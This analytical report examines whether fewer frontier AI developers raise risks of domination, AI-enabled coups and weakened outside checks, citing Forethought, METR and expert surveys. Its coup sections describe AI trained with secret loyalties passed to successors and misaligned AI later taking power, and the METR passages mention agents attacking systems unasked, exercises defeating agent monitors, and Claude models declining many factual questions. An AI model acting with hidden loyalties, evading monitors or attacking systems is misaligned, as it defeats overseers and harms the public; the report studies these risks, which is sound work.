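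In *Market Freedom as Antipower*, the political theorist Robert Taylor (2013) argues that being able to go elsewhere is the best protection against domination. He starts from an earlier definition of Pettit's, under which a dominating agent can interfere "with impunity and at will". Competition removes the impunity, because a company that treats customers badly loses them. Taylor's main example is a town with one employer, roughly like Butte, Montana, when the Anaconda copper company dominated its labour market. Workers in such a town have nobody else to work for, so even a generous wage is a kind of charity. Employers who must compete for the same workers have much less room for either charity or abuse.

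On this view, five companies are five masters only if leaving one is difficult or the others behave in the same way. Suppose a service is worth v a month to a user, the best alternative is worth u, and switching costs the equivalent of s a month. The company can worsen the user's terms by up to v − u + s before the user does better by leaving. If v is $1,000, u is $900 and s is $50, the limit is $150. If all the other companies adopt the same restriction and u falls to $300, the limit rises to $750, however many companies there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers generally agree that domination comes in degrees, and this limit is one rough measure of the degree.

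The leading frontier AI companies could plausibly impose similar restrictions, because each has a reason not to help its rivals. Taylor describes a comparable case in American hospitals, which often agree on nurses' pay and call it "wage standardization", so a nurse may have little choice even in a city with several hospitals.

Relying on customers to leave has two further weaknesses. They have to know that something is wrong, and Anthropic's first policy would have hidden that from them. A company also loses little by mistreating a very small group. The policy mainly affected fewer than one in a thousand organisations, and Anthropic stood to gain if some of them fell behind. Competition therefore protects typical customers better than it protects those a company would rather not serve.

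Coordination could turn several companies into a single dominating agent. Pettit says that a group dominates someone when each member knows that the others will support that member. Companies meet this condition if they agree on whom to exclude, but not if they merely happen to write similar terms. The antitrust waiver that Amodei wants would therefore be less risky if it covered a short list of safety measures than if it let the companies make any decision together. Pettit similarly says that lifeguards can carry out rescue plans without dominating swimmers, but would dominate them if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

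Contestability helps because a user with no good alternative today may get one if the company behaves badly. It helps less when entry is slow, since a researcher who loses access gains little from a rival that appears two years later. Open-weight models offer more certain protection because a developer cannot take back or secretly weaken a copy that someone else already holds. The best of them was about three months behind in Raschka's December comparison, which is close enough for most work, but users still need computers to run them. Taylor's theory, as he summarized it for the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, includes giving people the resources to leave, because a right to exit is of little use to someone who can't afford to exercise it.

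### Kolodny's objection that possible interference is everywhere

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, argues that the republican idea of domination is too broad. In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, which Pettit's paper answers, he argues that if everyone else decided to interfere with you, they would succeed. If the mere possibility of interference is domination, then all your neighbours together already dominate you. A police force strong enough to stop them could interfere with you too. Domination would be inescapable, so it would be useless as a complaint about companies or anything else.

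Pettit replies that Kolodny has confused two possibilities: that an existing agent can interfere with you now, and that such an agent will one day exist. In Pettit's view, only an existing agent dominates, and only if it knows that it has the power to interfere. Your neighbours have not formed a group and have no plan, so they do not dominate you, though they might someday.

The reply works well for frontier AI, because Anthropic exists, knows that it can restrict its models and has already done so. But it also limits what critics of entrenchment can claim. A rule that might produce an entrenched company in ten years does not subject anyone to domination today, and the usual questions about probability apply to it.

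Kolodny's second objection is harder to answer. In his 2025 replies to critics, he calls domination an unstable mixture of two concerns, one about safety from invasion and the other about social hierarchy. The case of the kind master does not separate them well, because slavery was wrong in so many ways that people may be reacting to the slave's low status instead of the master's unused power. Pettit has no proof that a power with no chance of being used harms anyone, so a reader who believes it does not can reasonably reject the argument at its fourth step.

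Kolodny's own objection is to relations of inferiority between people, which he thinks are less objectionable when they are brief, limited or easy to escape. This objection is awkward to apply to companies because he holds that only a human being can be someone's superior, so a customer would have to complain about the people who run the company. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's version of republicanism, in which the ability to interfere counts as domination only if it rests on a robust inequality of power. Kolodny replies that this is really a theory of hierarchy. On both accounts, lasting power that people cannot escape is more objectionable than a temporary lead.

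### Whether regulation only changes the master

If a company should not make the final decision, somebody else must, and that will usually be the state. An official who could approve or ban models at will would also dominate people, and it is much harder to leave a country than to cancel a subscription. Pettit would restrain the state through general laws, independent courts, elections and a right to contest decisions. When a decision goes against someone, they should have good reason to think that it was just "tough luck" and not the result of ill will from the authorities.

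Whether regulation reduces discretion therefore depends on how the law is worded. A law that lets an agency block any model it considers contrary to the public interest only moves the discretion from the company to the agency. There is less discretion overall if the agency must apply a published test, give written reasons by a deadline and defend them in court. European law already treats public bodies and private companies differently. Marciniak notes that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but does not make every private business decision grounds for a claim under the Charter.

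A law can also leave the first decision with the company and require it to notify users, explain refusals and accept outside review. Brandeis would probably have found this inadequate. In the 1912 presidential campaign he advised Woodrow Wilson to regulate competition rather than accept and supervise monopolies, because he doubted that governments could control companies of that size. His objection concerns whether review would work in practice. If it did, a large company would be acceptable under Pettit's theory.

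### When entrenchment is a wrong in this sense

The strict argument applies when people need what the company controls in order to exercise a basic liberty, have no adequate substitute they can afford, and cannot appeal to anyone independent. Entrenchment matters mainly because it prolongs the lack of a substitute. The number of companies matters only if it affects the substitutes people have. A water monopoly may have little arbitrary power over households if it must supply everyone on published terms and an ombudsman can overrule it. Ten AI companies would have much more power of this kind over their users if they all imposed the same restrictions, were hard to switch between and offered no appeal.

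By this standard, most people who used chatbots in late 2026 were not seriously dominated, because they could get nearly everything they needed from another company or an open-weight model. The argument is stronger for AI researchers and security teams whose work requires the best models. It would apply to more people if other professions came to need models that only a few companies could supply.

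## How fewer developers make a seizure of power easier

Pettit objects to a company's power over people even if the company never misuses it. A more common fear is that somebody will misuse it, in the worst case to take over a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group or even one person might use AI to do this. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The scenarios involve systems that outperform the best human experts at work such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought AI was still too limited to help much with a coup, but noted that many researchers considered such systems plausible within five or ten years.

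### How AI could replace cooperation

Anyone who seizes power today needs help from many people. Soldiers must obey, officials must carry out orders and workers must keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and a plot with many participants is hard to hide. According to Davidson and colleagues, mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

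AI could weaken this protection in four steps:

1. AI systems and robots replace many of the soldiers, officials and researchers whose cooperation a plotter would have needed.
2. Only a few organisations can build the best systems.
3. Nobody else has comparable systems, so outsiders struggle to detect or resist what insiders do with them.
4. A small group inside one of those organisations, or inside a government that controls it, acts without anyone else's consent.

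Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so the group would not have to replace a whole army.

Having fewer developers contributes directly to the second and third steps. Armies could automate even in a market with a hundred developers. Whether a small group can act alone also depends on how well a company or government restrains its own leaders.

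### Which dangers depend on the number of developers

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors: AI that is loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. A system is loyal in this sense if it follows a particular person's orders even when they conflict with the law or the institution's purpose.

The risk of AI systems being openly loyal to leaders depends least on the number of developers. In one scenario, an army facing a foreign threat buys robots to replace soldiers. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first if they conflict. Having ten competing robot makers would not prevent this mistake, because the customer decides who gives the orders. More suppliers could even make it easier for a president to find one willing to build what the others had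 refused to.

A head of state already has an army and legal authority, so the state may be a greater danger than any company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short working note, supports part of this objection. It considers what might happen if the first organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, then improved it very quickly. In that scenario, a private company would be the least likely kind of developer to become a de facto world government, because its own government has far more physical force, can monitor the company and can take it over. A government project would face no such check at home, although other countries could threaten it.

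The same note still concludes that a government-led project would be better, ideally one run jointly by several democracies. A company's chief executive or largest shareholders might control its AI, and corporate boards were not designed to govern political power. The state's superior force is also a weaker check if the company's AI can overcome it, or if officials take part in the seizure of power.

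The risk from secret loyalties depends more on the number of developers. A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while working for somebody else. A chief executive might replace engineers with AI that follows orders, then tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could pass the loyalty to its successor, and an army could eventually buy a system that has it. In 2025 this would have taken a lot of skilled work and colleagues would probably have noticed, but automated research would remove most of those colleagues.

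Outside inspectors might miss a secret loyalty in a developer's AI if their AI were much weaker. Several equally capable developers could check one another's systems, and an army could use one company's AI to watch another's. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that armies buy from several suppliers, so that no single one could subvert enough weapons for a coup. They add that the suppliers should not all use one developer's AI to design their products, because ten robot makers that relied on the same AI could all pass on the same hidden loyalty or security flaw.

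Exclusive access depends most on the number of developers. If many organisations had equally powerful AI, they could keep one another in check. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier projects to fall because of rising costs, the possible advantage of automating research first, and pressure on governments to centralise development. A leader could then extend its lead by buying more chips, sabotaging rivals or lobbying for restrictions on them. Such lobbying connects the coup scenarios to cost-raising rules, since a rule that holds followers back could prolong an otherwise brief lead.

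Suppose a group plans to seize power with an AI system and needs to use it for some months before anyone else has its equal. The plan works only if rivals take longer than that to catch up. A group that needed a year would run out of time if its rivals were four months behind, but not if a rule had driven those rivals out of the market.

Access can also become exclusive within a company. An executive might demand a version of the company's best model without safeguards or monitoring, claiming it would improve productivity. Most AI researchers currently need the best models for their work, but a company that automated that work could restrict those models to a few senior people. More competition would not solve this problem, because each competing company could have such an executive.

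### From several projects to one

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson ask what would change if Western governments replaced several leading AI projects with one. In what they call a rough research note, they tentatively oppose centralisation because it would concentrate power.

If only one project remained, no rival could expose its malpractice. A competing developer has the technical skill to recognise a suspicious system and a commercial reason to report it. The remaining project would also absorb resources its rivals had used, and customers could no longer punish it for building AI that favoured its developer.

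Everyone else would also have less access to advanced AI. Competing companies have strong reasons to sell better products sooner, more cheaply and to more people. A sole project could keep its best systems to itself without losing customers to competitors. Hadshar and Davidson have in mind AI far more capable than a good chatbot, so people without access would have much less power to shape their own lives or resist whoever controlled the project.

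The third change would be closer ties to government. Senior officials have limited time ("there's only one President", as Hadshar and Davidson put it), so they could work closely with one project but not with ten. The project would gain government resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. That would make it easier for a president to misuse the project, and harder for officials to stop a chief executive whose systems they relied on.

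Good design could reduce all three effects. A sole project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, while courts and legislators supervised it. Hadshar and Davidson consider these arrangements less robust than competition because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops selling to the public loses revenue to its rivals. A sole project would have no rivals, and by the time it stopped sharing its models, it might be powerful enough to change the rule that required it to share them.

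### Three companies or ten

A rule that raises costs is more likely to leave three companies instead of ten than to create a single project, so Hadshar and Davidson's argument applies only partly. Each company would still have two capable rivals that could expose it and customers it could lose, though it might keep its best model internal if using the model earned more than selling it. The concern about government applies more fully, because a president could work closely with three chief executives, and three could collude more easily than ten.

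On the other side, every additional developer is another organisation whose leaders might attempt a seizure. A simple model shows when the protection from rivals outweighs this. Suppose there are n equally capable companies. In each, the chance that someone attempts a seizure is p, and the chance that the attempt succeeds if no rival interferes is s. Each rival independently has a chance d of exposing and stopping it. The expected number of successful seizures is then

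n × p × s × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹

The table compares the result with that for a single company, keeping p and s the same throughout.

| Chance that each rival stops an attempt | One company | Three companies | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

Ten companies are safer than three in this model if each rival has more than about a 16 per cent chance of stopping an attempt. When rivals are poor at stopping attempts, each new company adds more danger than protection. Three companies can be worse than either one or ten, because there are more possible plotters than with one company but few rivals to stop them.

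The model understates the risk from a single company. A sole project would have more resources and closer government ties, so its s would probably be higher. Davidson and colleagues judge that the risk would be significantly higher with a sole project, though still serious with several. But the model also overstates the value of having many rivals, because it assumes that they succeed or fail independently. A secret loyalty that escaped one company's tests would probably escape similar tests elsewhere.

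Real companies also differ in capability. A developer two years behind the leader could probably neither seize power nor detect a sophisticated attempt. Driving out seven such developers would change little at first, but it would do harm later if one or two of them would otherwise have caught up and become effective rivals. A rule's effect on this danger therefore depends more on whether it prevents companies from reaching the frontier than on how many it removes from the wider market.

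### Who could use the strongest models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's explanation that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. For this one ability, that is close to the level Davidson and colleagues had in mind a year earlier. Anthropic gave access to nearly 50 partners at first and invited about 150 more organisations in June. Its *Project Glasswing* page lists its rivals Google and Microsoft among the launch partners.

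About 200 organisations were invited, several of them competitors, so no small group had exclusive access to the model. The scheme also resembles Davidson and colleagues' advice that developers share hacking abilities first with the people who defend critical systems. But the partners could use the model only as long as Anthropic let them, and the public still had to wait.

Then the US government began deciding who could have access. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply. Two weeks later the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On the same day OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model,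 GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20 of them, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI described the arrangement as temporary and objected to making it the long-term default.

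These events support the objection that the state may be the greater danger. They also support Hadshar and Davidson's point about close ties, because officials needed the cooperation of only two companies to control access to some of the world's most capable models. Other countries had little influence over the outcome. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of countries that depend on foreign AI, puts the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90 per cent. It also reports that businesses lost access to Anthropic's models even when they used them through another company's cloud service. Still, the government restricted the models because it feared hackers, and blocking a model is very different from using it to take power.

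Developers also had models that they did not release to anyone outside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that an internal Anthropic model appeared more powerful than Mythos 5. The advantage seems to have been modest. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", with a smaller jump than the one that produced Mythos Preview. The coup scenarios require a far larger lead.

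Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November some employees of the two companies feared that their unreleased models were too powerful ever to release. The article is evidence of a growing gap between internal and public models, but it also shows a check that still works, since many people inside the companies know about these models and some will talk to a reporter. Automating their jobs would remove that check.

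The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to widen. Releasing a model requires safeguards, legal work and extra training for everyday tasks, which take effort away from building the next model. A company that expects to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, may care more about getting there first than about selling today's models. If he is right, competition could encourage leading companies to keep their models secret, whereas Hadshar and Davidson expect competition to make companies sell them. Having more companies at the frontier would then do less to widen public access, although the companies could still check one another.

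Patel proposes that no company be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for 90 days. He argues that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for designing the next one. The rule would limit how far ahead of everyone else a company could get in secret. But he would let companies make the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. That exception would leave the company with exclusive use of the ability that matters most for planting secret loyalties.

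### How experts rated power centralisation

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk within their expertise. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

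Power centralisation had a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the highest score of 3.49. On average, the experts gave it an 18 per cent chance (95 per cent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. The average fell to 11 per cent if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. When the experts chose their top three concerns, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

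The study's 18 per cent figure covers any concentration of power and resources among those who own or can use powerful AI that results in unfair benefits and greater inequality. An expert could have been thinking of a dictator, a very rich company or a badly divided economy, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of a coup. The survey also did not ask whether the danger would be greater with three developers than with ten.

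The experts were almost equally worried about competition. They gave the race between developers or states a severity of 3.49 and a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, which fell to 7 per cent with pragmatic efforts. The confidence intervals for the two risks overlap too much for the survey to justify ranking one above the other. The estimate for racing fell further, perhaps because the experts thought racing was easier to control, but Saeri and colleagues warn that their design cannot show why some risks fell more than others.

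All these probabilities may be too high. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The panel disagreed particularly about risks without historical precedents, including power centralisation. The study is good evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, but their probabilities are weak evidence of how likely it is.

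### If the AI does not obey its owners

Most of these scenarios assume that powerful AI does what its owners want. If it is misaligned, pursuing aims its developers did not intend, who owns it may matter less than whether anyone can control it. People who expect misalignment may prefer fewer developers, because a race could leave less time to solve it.

Davidson and colleagues reply that a coup is possible whether or not developers know how to align AI. Developers who know how can align it with one person. Developers who have failed without realising it could supply a would-be dictator with systems that help with the coup and later take power for themselves. Replacing human soldiers with obedient machines would make takeover easier for a person or an AI. Missing a hidden aim in a model would too, whoever or whatever put it there, so better inspection of models would help against both kinds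 of takeover.

The danger of misalignment can still be a reason to want fewer developers, even though having fewer makes a seizure of power easier. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from misalignment below 10 per cent, which they acknowledge is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who put it at 50 per cent could accept all their claims about power and still want a single project if that would substantially reduce the risk.

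Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) conclude in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow. They count a loss of human control as permanent only if people no longer have a realistic way to restore it. Rivals can provide one by overtaking a leader before it can stop them.

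## How fewer firms weaken independent checks

A company can misjudge its own model even when nobody is trying to seize power. Its tests may miss a dangerous ability, or its staff may explain away a warning because a launch is due. Someone outside the company then has to catch the mistake. If the same few companies stay at the frontier for years, fewer outsiders can do this, and those who can depend more on the companies they check.

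### Who can catch a developer's mistake

| Who checks | What they need | What entrenchment can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Comparable expertise, access to the other company's models, a reason to speak up | Some of the rivals, and the willingness of the rest to criticise one another |
| Third-party evaluators | Inside access, money from elsewhere, freedom to publish | Other developers to work with if one shuts them out |
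| Academics | Models they can study in detail, computing power | Developers that publish their methods |
| Users of open-weight models | A downloadable model close to the frontier | The followers that release such models |
| Employees | Another employer who wants their skills, freedom to talk | Places to go |

Hadshar and Davidson point out that rival developers have the skill to spot a flaw and a commercial reason to report it. But a company that exposes a rival's flaw can expect equally close scrutiny of its own models in return. An unspoken agreement not to scrutinize one another would be easier for three companies to keep than for ten.

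A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. An evaluator that works with ten developers loses a tenth of its access if one of them shuts it out. If it works with only three, it loses a third, so it has more reason to avoid offending them.

Employees often see problems first, and they can leave. In the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei describes how their choice of employer can also put pressure on other companies. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, but the mechanism is plausible. It works only if at least two employers want the same people and behave differently.

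Resigning works better as a check on a company when the person leaving can also criticise it publicly. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned and publicly complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic later that month. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff who criticised the company could lose their shares. OpenAI dropped those terms after reporters exposed them.

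Employees don't always use their power to leave for another firm in favour of caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within days. By threatening to leave, the employees overturned a decision by the board responsible for checking him.

Someone who leaves can also join a university, an evaluator or a government testing body, usually for much less money. But outside the frontier companies they may lose access to the systems that worried them.

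### How much each extra checker adds

Suppose that each of n checkers has a chance p of catching a particular flaw, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each checker has an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a flaw, two checkers catch it 51 per cent of the time and five catch it 83 per cent of the time. Going from five checkers to two therefore raises the share of flaws that everybody misses from 17 to 49 per cent.

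Like rivals looking for a secret loyalty, real checkers often miss the same things. Suppose that for a share r of flaws, all the checkers succeed or fail together. The chance of detection becomes

r × p + (1 − r) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

When r is one half, five checkers catch only about 57 per cent of flaws. The last column of the table shows what happens if each checker also becomes twice as good.

| Checkers | 30% chance each, all independent | 30% chance each, half of flaws shared | 60% chance each, half of flaws shared |
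|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 41% | 72% |
| 5 | 83% | 57% | 79% |
| 9 | 96% | 63% | 80% |

If each checker has a 30 per cent chance of catching any given flaw, and for half of flaws the checkers all succeed or all fail together, then no number of checkers can be expected to catch more than 65 per cent of flaws. Under the same assumption, two checkers with a 60 per cent chance each would catch 72 per cent on average. A company that gives two evaluators full access could therefore face better scrutiny than one that a dozen outsiders can examine only from a distance. This is the main reason why concentration need not weaken checks, and it depends on the company's willingness to give that access.

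Checkers also need to be free to publish the flaws they find. Suppose the two good checkers find 72 per cent of flaws but the developer lets them publish only half of those, so the public learns of 36 per cent. Adding seven more checkers under the same veto raises that figure only to 40 per cent. A single outsider who had a 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw and needed no permission to publish would inform the public nearly as well. The developer might still fix the flaws it kept quiet about, but nobody outside could tell whether it had.

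### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers and evaluators increasingly use AI models to check other AI models, so it matters whether models from different companies have different blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

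In one set of results, 71 models each answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random guessing.

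Pairs of models from the same company agreed on their mistakes more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first set. Accuracy mattered much more there. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13 points more often, regardless of which companies made them. In the larger set the two effects were closer, at about 7 points for a shared company and 5 for accuracy. A model from a different company is therefore a more independent checker than another model from the same company, but perhaps not by much.

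Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market that works like the detection formula. Each firm uses a language model to rank the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Fewer than six independent firms would have produced that result, so the other fourteen added almost nothing to applicants' chances. Good judges would presumably also have rejected some of those applicants as a poor match for the job, so shared error explains only part of the gap.

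Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions even if they have nothing else in common. The measure removes this expected agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

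If two models agree on 90 per cent of answers and chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, their similarity is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. A score of zero means they agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. They found that models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

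The researchers then had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67 per cent, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, which had known answers, by 51 per cent to 41.

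Both papers used exam-style questions and models that are now old, and neither tested whether models share safety flaws. Other developers might easily spot a strange habit that comes from one company's training method. The figure of one half in the table is therefore only an illustration. But the results weaken any argument that only counts companies, because losing a developer that works in an unusual way could remove much more independent scrutiny than losing one whose models resemble everyone else's.

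The studies are also examples of the academic check. Both groups used question-by-question results that leaderboards had published. Kim and colleagues could properly test the effect of a shared design only on open models, because proprietary developers often don't disclose enough about theirs. If open developers left the market, outsiders would find it harder to learn even how similar the remaining models were.

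### What companies have let others see

Rivals have checked each other by agreement at least once. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

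Each company had granted this access itself and could have ended it. Early that August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic promised to keep allowing safety tests.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has the longest record of outside access. In 2023, under its earlier name ARC Evals, it tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude before their release. METR later asked people not to call this auditing. Non-disclosure agreements covered all the work, and METR lacked the access a proper evaluation would need.

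By October 2025 METR had much more access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on aims of its own. Anthropic shared the full text of its report and an internal critique, and let METR question key employees. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's tests could miss some misaligned reasoning. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. After both sides revised their documents, 3 significant and 9 minor problems remained. Anthropic withheld relatively little from the public version, and METR judged the redactions reasonable.

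In early 2026 the access spread to other companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR also lists two three-week exercises in which outsiders tried to defeat companies' systems for monitoring their own agents. A METR employee did this at Anthropic in the spring, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did it at OpenAI in the autumn. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses.

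METR's work can also change what a developer tells the public. In May 2026, METR published both an original and an updated review of part of another Anthropic risk report, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text (METR, 2026). METR also investigated an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to. Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with OpenAI, cited that investigation when he gave the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

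One test of these arrangements came on 5 November 2026. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

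In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this unwelcome finding. The news reached a wide audience through stories such as ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

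The public could not check how METR had reached its view. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether the findings depended on the redacted evidence. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

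METR saw far more in 2026 than in 2025, but it could publish a smaller share of the important evidence. Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Competition therefore made this independent check less open. An entrenched company with no close rivals would have less commercial reason for such secrecy, but also less reason to give outsiders access.

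### Embedded evaluators and their critics

METR did the November work partly under a plan that Amodei announced in September. He wants each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the company's training process as well as its finished products. He compares this with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic immediately committed to the plan and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

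In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. It also quoted Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

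Karpf had objected to the plan within days of the essay's publication. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government places them in the banks and can impose severe fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who has the same skills but earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and matching Anthropic's salaries would probably require money from people who have invested in the company. Karpf compares the likely result with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

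Having few developers makes the salary problem worse. If ten companies were hiring, an evaluator could criticise one and still hope to work for the other nine. With three or four, each critical report would hurt the evaluator's job prospects more.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". The essay's most serious charge is that METR lacks independence. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there.

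Gyges also thinks that METR is too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands, and that Anthropic can remove evaluators who don't "play nice". Size may become less of a problem, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If that total includes the RAND money, the RAND money is about a seventh of it. METR published criticism of Anthropic in November, which is some evidence against the second concern. But the finding did not force Anthropic to cancel a product, so METR's independence has not yet been tested by a disagreement that would cost Anthropic a lot of money.

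Nothing METR published in November resolves the concern that a company can remove outside evaluators. Anthropic let METR's team in voluntarily and could ask it to leave. The main penalty would be embarrassment, and an entrenched company could withstand more of it because its customers would have nowhere better to go.

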